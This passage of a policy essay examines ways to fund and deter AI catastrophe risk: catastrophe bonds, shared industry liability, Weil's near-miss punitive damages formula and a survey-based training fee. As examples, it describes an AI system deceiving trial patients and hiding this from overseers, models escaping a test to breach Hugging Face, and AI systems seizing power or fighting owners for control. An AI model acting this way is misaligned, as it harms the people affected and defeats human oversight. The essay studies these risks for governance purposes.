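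u(r) = Pr(no trigger) × u(R).

The case where the trigger is met adds nothing to expected utility, because u(0) = 0. Suppose a = 1 and the safe return is 4%, so r = 1.04. If investors think the trigger has a 2% chance of being met, R must be about 1.078, a return of 7.8%. Since u(R) never reaches 1, the probability of no trigger must be greater than u(1.04), or about 0.65. Above a trigger probability of about 35%, no return is high enough to attract investors.

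The probability comes from what investors believe about the AI system's impact, which can be good or bad. Their beliefs form a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with mean μ and spread s, and the bond fails if the impact is at or below a negative threshold, τ. The model yields two propositions:

1. R falls as μ rises. Investors accept a lower return from a system that they expect to do more good.
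2. R rises with s if, and only if, τ is below μ. This is the normal case, in which investors expect the system to do better than the trigger. More uncertainty then makes a very bad outcome more likely, so investors want a higher return.

Papyshev and his co-authors conclude that a developer can reduce its costs by making its system safer or by explaining it better. But they take investors' beliefs as given in their model and don't show that those beliefs are accurate. A developer that merely persuades investors its system is safe gets the same discount as one that makes its system safe. Disclosure could also raise the developer's costs if it alarms investors.

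A second problem is that, in the model, a narrower trigger reduces the yield because it protects investors' money. Papyshev and his co-authors expect investors to demand a higher yield when a trigger is too narrow or too vague, but this may well be true only of vague terms. If the developer in the example rewrote its terms so that the chance of a payout fell from 2% to 1%, R would fall from 1.078 to 1.059, although the system would be no safer and fewer victims would be compensated. The auditors would have to stop this, because neither the developer nor the investors would want to.

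### What the price would reveal

Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, so a pension fund can add hurricane bonds to a portfolio of shares without much increasing its risk of a very bad year. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably cause losses on AI catastrophe bonds and AI shares at the same time. Reti and Weil reply that investors could bet against technology shares while they hold the bonds. The bet would pay off in a catastrophe but lose money in every year that those shares rose. The bonds could still sell, but investors would probably want a higher coupon than on a comparable hurricane bond to make up for those losses.

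Both proposals also depend on auditors. Weil objects to verifiers hired by the developers they check, and the same objection applies to a safety index if developers choose and pay the people who score them. Papyshev and his co-authors suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, that auditors not sell consulting to the companies they check, and that an oversight board re-examine a random sample of audit reports. Rotation looks the most useful, because it would stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors with repeat business.

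Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because weak demand at plausible prices would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But weak demand could equally mean that investors disliked the trigger or stayed away because they couldn't estimate the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that the market would reveal much, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk before a bond could be sold.

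Even if an AI bond sold, its price alone wouldn't reveal how likely investors thought a trigger was, because the price would also depend on how much they disliked risk. Suppose the bond, like Beazley's riskiest notes, paid 10.5 percentage points more than a safe asset. In Papyshev's model, with a = 1, this would mean that investors put the chance of a trigger at about 5%. If they disliked risk more, with a at about 2.4, they would demand the same return for a chance of 2%.

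The cyber bond market shows that sales volume can be a poor measure of danger. Strong demand let Beazley raise its late 2025 bond from $200 million to $300 million, and Reinsurance News put its total at $670 million. Evans (2026) reports in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that for at least eight months afterward, no insurer sold a cyber bond under Rule 144A, the usual route to large American investors. The rating agency S&P attributed the gap to plentiful ordinary reinsurance, as Willard (2026) reports in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*.

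During the same months, the cyber industry was worrying about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security holes by itself. The investment manager Man Group said existing bonds were built to withstand turbulence from the model (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). On November 23, Beazley returned to the market for at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The long gap before its return seems to have had more to do with the price of reinsurance than with the risk of an attack.

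Catastrophe bonds still provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, by Trout and colleagues' figures. Leung and colleagues found in May 2026 that no market for AI catastrophe bonds had formed, because nobody had agreed on a measurable trigger. No developer appears to have issued one since.

### Sharing losses with rivals and the state

Friedman would raise the ceiling by making developers liable for one another. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. State guaranty funds for insurance companies already work this way when one of their members fails.

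The imaginary firm with $50 billion and a small chance of causing $1 trillion of harm shows why this might change behaviour. If its rivals could pay another $450 billion between them, the industry would bear half of the expected harm instead of 5%. The $100 million safety measure would still save the firm only $25 million a year, but it would save its rivals $225 million. They would have good reason to insist on it, or even to pay for it, if they could find out about the danger in time.

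The obvious worry is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has first. It would then lose as much as under current law, so its incentive to be careful would be no weaker. He hesitates, though, because bankruptcy could destroy a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. He therefore considers exceptions in which the rivals' money would be treated as a loan. Exceptions would bring the moral hazard back, and every large developer would claim to deserve one. The formula he suggests for dividing the bill is also weak because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is but are poor guides to how careful it is.

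American nuclear operators have shared liability for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, all the operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The operators pay their share only after an accident. This is much cheaper than a catastrophe bond because no money is set aside in advance, but it works only if the operators can pay when they have to. The $13 billion comes to $130 million for each of roughly 100 reactors, whereas five AI developers splitting the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each, perhaps just after an accident had caused their share prices to collapse.

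The moral hazard in Price-Anderson comes from the top layer, since operators don't pay for harm above their limit. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has so far earned the government a modest profit. But no accident has yet been large enough to draw on even the operators' shared layer, so the profit is weak evidence of what the guarantee is worth. Allen wants Congress to prepare a similar layered backstop for AI losses that hit many companies at once.

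The federal terrorism insurance programme, set up after the September 11 attacks, supports insurers directly. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay a deductible based on their premiums. If the losses are large enough, the government pays most of the rest. When total insured losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. The surcharge would work especially badly for AI, because unrelated businesses that buy commercial insurance would help pay for a developer's accident, and the developer would have little reason to prevent it.

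*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) combines several of these ideas. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. The nuclear operators' layer, by contrast, covers catastrophes. Sharing routine losses could weaken developers' incentives to take care, and these are the losses on which insurers have the most data and could charge careless firms more than careful ones. Using the pool for routine losses would also leave the government with more of the catastrophic risk, so the scheme depends heavily on what the government charges and which safety conditions it sets.

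Trout and colleagues argue that the government is exposed to these losses anyway, because nobody would believe a promise not to help the victims of an AI disaster. If it commits itself in advance, it can demand something in return, such as better security, more disclosure and a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. To set the premium, it would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. One proposal would base the charge on surveys of experts.

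## Damages for near misses and fees for harm nobody could pay

Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody able to collect damages. Weil has argued since his earliest work on AI liability that courts should charge developers for such risks after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe. The victims of the smaller harm would sue, and the court would award them compensatory damages for their injuries plus punitive damages that reflect the expected cost of the catastrophe.

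Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. Some patients become seriously ill and sue. The system was misaligned, meaning it did not pursue its goal in the way its developers intended, but the misalignment came to light in a drug trial rather than in something far worse. Weil argues that the developers had no good reason to be confident beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way.

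Weil (2024) gives example figures for the case in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

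### The formula

Some injuries have more to do with the catastrophic risk than others. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, therefore gives a more general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected non-compensable harm from the defendant's conduct: the probability of each catastrophe times its size, added up.
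- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

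A patient deceived by the system might have a high EP, because preventing that deception would probably also make more dangerous deception less likely. A patient who fell ill because the system misread a dosage table might have a low EP.

For illustration, suppose a system had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and the court values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. N is then 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $1 billion. If the plaintiff's compensatory damages are $2 million, the total compensable harm is $100 million and EP/EA is 1.5, the plaintiff receives

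$1 billion × (2/100) × 1.5 = $30 million.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil paired this risk with a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each, times one in a million, come to $80 billion, so N rises to $81 billion and the same plaintiff receives $2.43 billion. Almost all of the award now depends on the chance of extinction, the number for which the jury has the least evidence. If the jury thought that chance was one in ten million, the plaintiff would receive $270 million.

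The plaintiffs would receive about N in total. The imaginary firm from the earlier sections has $50 billion, so it could pay $1 billion but not $81 billion. For the largest risks, a firm may be as unable to pay the punitive award as the damages it replaces.

When N is smaller, the incentive could be much stronger than any that an insurance premium provides. For the imaginary firm, N is about $1 billion a year. If it expected to pay all of that, the $100 million safety measure that halves its risk would save it $500 million a year, compared with the $10 million an insurer would save under a $20 billion policy.

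### What counts as the total harm

Weil uses two definitions of CT, and whether the firm should expect to pay all of N depends on which one applies. He first defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm. He then says that a developer will presumably withdraw a system after a near miss, so the court need only estimate the harm the system has actually done. His drug trial figures also use actual harm. The two definitions give very different results when a near miss is unlikely.

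Suppose N is $1 billion and the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. If CT means expected harm, the plaintiffs' injuries are ten times CT, and together they receive $10 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its average payment is $1 billion, which equals N.

If CT means actual harm, the plaintiffs' shares add up to one, and together they receive $1 billion. The developer's average payment is then only $100 million, which is N times the chance of any near miss. The imaginary firm's $100 million safety measure would therefore reduce its average punitive damages by only $50 million a year, so the firm would probably reject it.

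Expected harm is therefore the better definition, but it makes the awards harder to collect. If N is $81 billion, a near miss that had a 10% chance of happening would cost the developer $810 billion. Rarer near misses require larger awards, so the court is more likely to face a choice between charging too little and ordering a sum nobody can pay.

### Obstacles in American law

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, not just carelessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove recklessness in AI cases. He would drop the requirement, because compensation can be too low to deter a company whether or not it was reckless. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but the courts did not follow it. State courts can change the rule, but Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to. A state legislature could also change it by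 statute.

The requirement may be less of a barrier where a developer knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. But he also warns that liability discourages companies from testing for risks and disclosing them, because their records can show that they knew. Weil's scheme could make this worse, since a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk would be evidence for a larger N. Weil would base N on what the developer knew or should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence, but plaintiffs would still have to show what a more thorough developer would have found.

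A second difficulty is that courts limit the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages under the Constitution's due process clause. They have been reluctant to allow high ratios, although Weil notes that some precedents do. In his drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1, and in the illustrative case it rises from 15 to 1 to more than 1,200 to 1 once the jury includes extinction. A statute can't override the Constitution, but Weil thinks it would help by giving developers clear notice of what they might owe, which would address part of the Supreme Court's concern.

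Courts also have no precedent for charging a defendant for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Punitive damages meant to make up for weak deterrence usually address harm that the defendant did cause but for which many victims won't sue. State courts could extend the principle, though legislation is again the more likely route. Weil points out that in almost every state, relatives can sue over a wrongful death for what they lost, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that a court would go that far, but recommends that states change their statutes.

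State insurance law could also limit Weil's scheme. Some states forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, on the ground that insurance would weaken the punishment. Weil wants compulsory insurance partly because an insurer is likely to be more cautious than a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. In those states, the premium would not reflect near-miss damages, and plaintiffs could collect them only from the developer's own assets. A legislature that adopted Weil's scheme could lift the ban in the same statute.

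According to the abstract of Weil's 2024 article on tort law, three other parts of his plan need legislation: the insurance mandate, a rule that sends part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and an announcement of the new liability before the first case. Courts can only decide cases as they arise, but developers need to know the rule earlier, when they decide whether to train or release a model.

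Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes AI will be an exception, because liability is a milder step than the bans and moratoriums some people propose. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties pushed in autumn 2026 to hold the makers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse.

### Catastrophes without a warning

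Near-miss damages do not address catastrophes that happen without an earlier near miss. A highly capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, and then cause that harm on its first attempt. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his scheme would not work for such risks.

Weil replies that his proposal needs fewer near misses than people might think. Developers only have to believe that a dangerous system would probably have a near miss before it caused a catastrophe. If that belief makes them careful enough, courts may never have to award the damages. Weil also expects some misaligned systems to reveal themselves early, because their goals are narrow or short-term, or because they try to seize power before they are able to. But he told AXRP that he doesn't know how often different kinds of harm would come with a warning. Nobody else has good evidence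 either, and the answer probably varies with the danger. A system that attacks computers may fail many times in public, while a person who uses AI to develop a pathogen might do no visible harm until releasing it.

A developer could also prevent near misses without reducing the larger danger. It might train the drug trial system not to deceive patients but leave it willing to deceive people when the stakes were higher. Weil answers that the formula does not reward this, because a measure that reduces CT without reducing N would lower the developer's compensatory damages but not its average punitive damages, unless it eliminated compensable harm entirely.

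This is true only if CT means expected harm. Suppose the developer cuts its chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If CT is expected harm, the award after a near miss doubles and the average payment stays at $1 billion. If CT is actual harm, the award stays the same, so the average payment falls from $100 million to $50 million and the developer would profit from hiding the problem.

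A developer could also keep quiet about incidents that the law doesn't require it to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine this gap in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Near-miss damages would give developers a much stronger reason to stay silent, so the scheme would also have to require reporting.

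### Was the Hugging Face breach a near miss?

The breach looks much like the kind of case Weil has in mind, because OpenAI's models escaped from a test but did limited damage. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, describes the known loss of data as "fairly benign", because the models took only the answers to a test of hacking ability. He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Models with a more harmful aim might have had just as long to act. Weil argues that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures of safeguards and containment, which suggests a high EP.

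The breach provides less evidence about N. A court would have to decide what chance of catastrophe a reasonable developer would have seen when it set up the test. OpenAI could argue that its models had a narrow aim. Weil accepts that a developer may have risked little if it could show that it was confident in advance that the aim would be narrow, but a company that did not expect its models to escape would struggle to show this.

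It is also uncertain whether the company is liable at all. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat this as an open question under the federal computer crime law, since no human told the models to break in. They note that Anthropic's models also gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests, so this kind of failure does seem to come with warnings.

In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Proof of that could support a finding of recklessness. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to prevent further hacking and that OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even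 if the group proves its allegations, a court that followed existing precedent would not award damages for a catastrophe that never happened.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests that juries rely on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, and then the chance that a capable system would do it. If both were 1%, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each route's combined chance by its harm and adding the results would give a minimum for N, because the evaluators would have missed some routes.

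He admits these estimates are hard to make. But juries already award damages for pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and he thinks juries' errors will matter little if they are not biased in one direction. He adds that regulators face the same problem with less evidence, because they must write rules before anything has gone wrong.

Unbiased errors can still leave the developer paying too little. Suppose juries are equally likely to set N at $1 billion or $81 billion. The average award is $41 billion, but a firm with $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its average payment is only $25.5 billion. Hindsight is also a problem. Weil wants N to reflect what the developer should have known beforehand, and says evaluators shouldn't raise their estimates just because a near miss occurred. Jurors who have just heard from the injured patients may struggle to follow that instruction.

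The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a scheme that doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. His *Foom Liability* is about an AI system that rapidly improves itself and escapes control. Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms, carry compulsory insurance, and owe

D = (M + H) × F^k,

where D is the damages and H is the victims' harm. Policymakers would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one. The exponent k (Hanson's own letter is N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

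- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

If M and H are each $10 million and F is 2, five conditions produce damages of $640 million, and a sixth doubles them. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, gives every condition the same weight, and treats many matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. These criticisms are fair, but a jury could more easily judge whether a system stole property than whether it had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well, and says a legislature could write one into law.

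### A fee based on expert surveys

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of near-miss damages. First, such damages are unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a change across all of tort law. Second, harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the connection between those harms and catastrophic risk inconsistently and without much of the available information. Fourth, developers would learn so little from the threat of damages about what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

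The last criticism seems the strongest. A developer deciding on a safety measure today would have to guess whether a near miss will happen, whether the victims will win, and how a jury will then assess the risk. Trout would instead have the government charge a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probability in a regular survey. Because the developer would pay before training, the fee could cover catastrophes that give no warning.

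The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster within five years, and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose they typically predict that 20% will put the chance above 1 in 10,000, but 30% do. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, even though most experts chose it. Experts also score higher if they accurately predict how the others answer.

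The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Experts who believe the risk is high will usually expect more of their colleagues to share that view than other experts do. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their view is, which makes it their best answer. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for an expert who believes that enough of the others are also honest, and the method works without waiting for a disaster to show who was right.

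Developers have an incentive to under-report the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. If a developer's answer could lower a $1 billion fee by 1%, lying would save it $10 million. Trout suggests making the reward for a good score large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, which might tempt it to exaggerate the danger. Trout would also ensure that most respondents are independent experts, fine developers that collude, reward whistleblowers, and stop participants from running their own surveys just before the official one.

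The fee revenue could help pay for safety research. Under Quadratic Financing, developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This favours research that is useful to the whole industry, although developers could abuse it by agreeing to back each other's projects.

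Weil told AXRP that he likes taxes on harmful activities in general but doubts that one would suit AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trout criticises the government's fees for nuclear operators on similar grounds. They depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. His own fee would avoid this problem only if the experts knew enough about each developer's precautions to give the developer credit for them.

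Trout says the available studies of both methods fit the theory, but researchers need to do more tests. A survey that set fees of a billion dollars or more would give developers much more to gain from cheating. The scoring method also rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if most of them shared the same mistaken view of the risk, they could all answer truthfully and still set the wrong fee.
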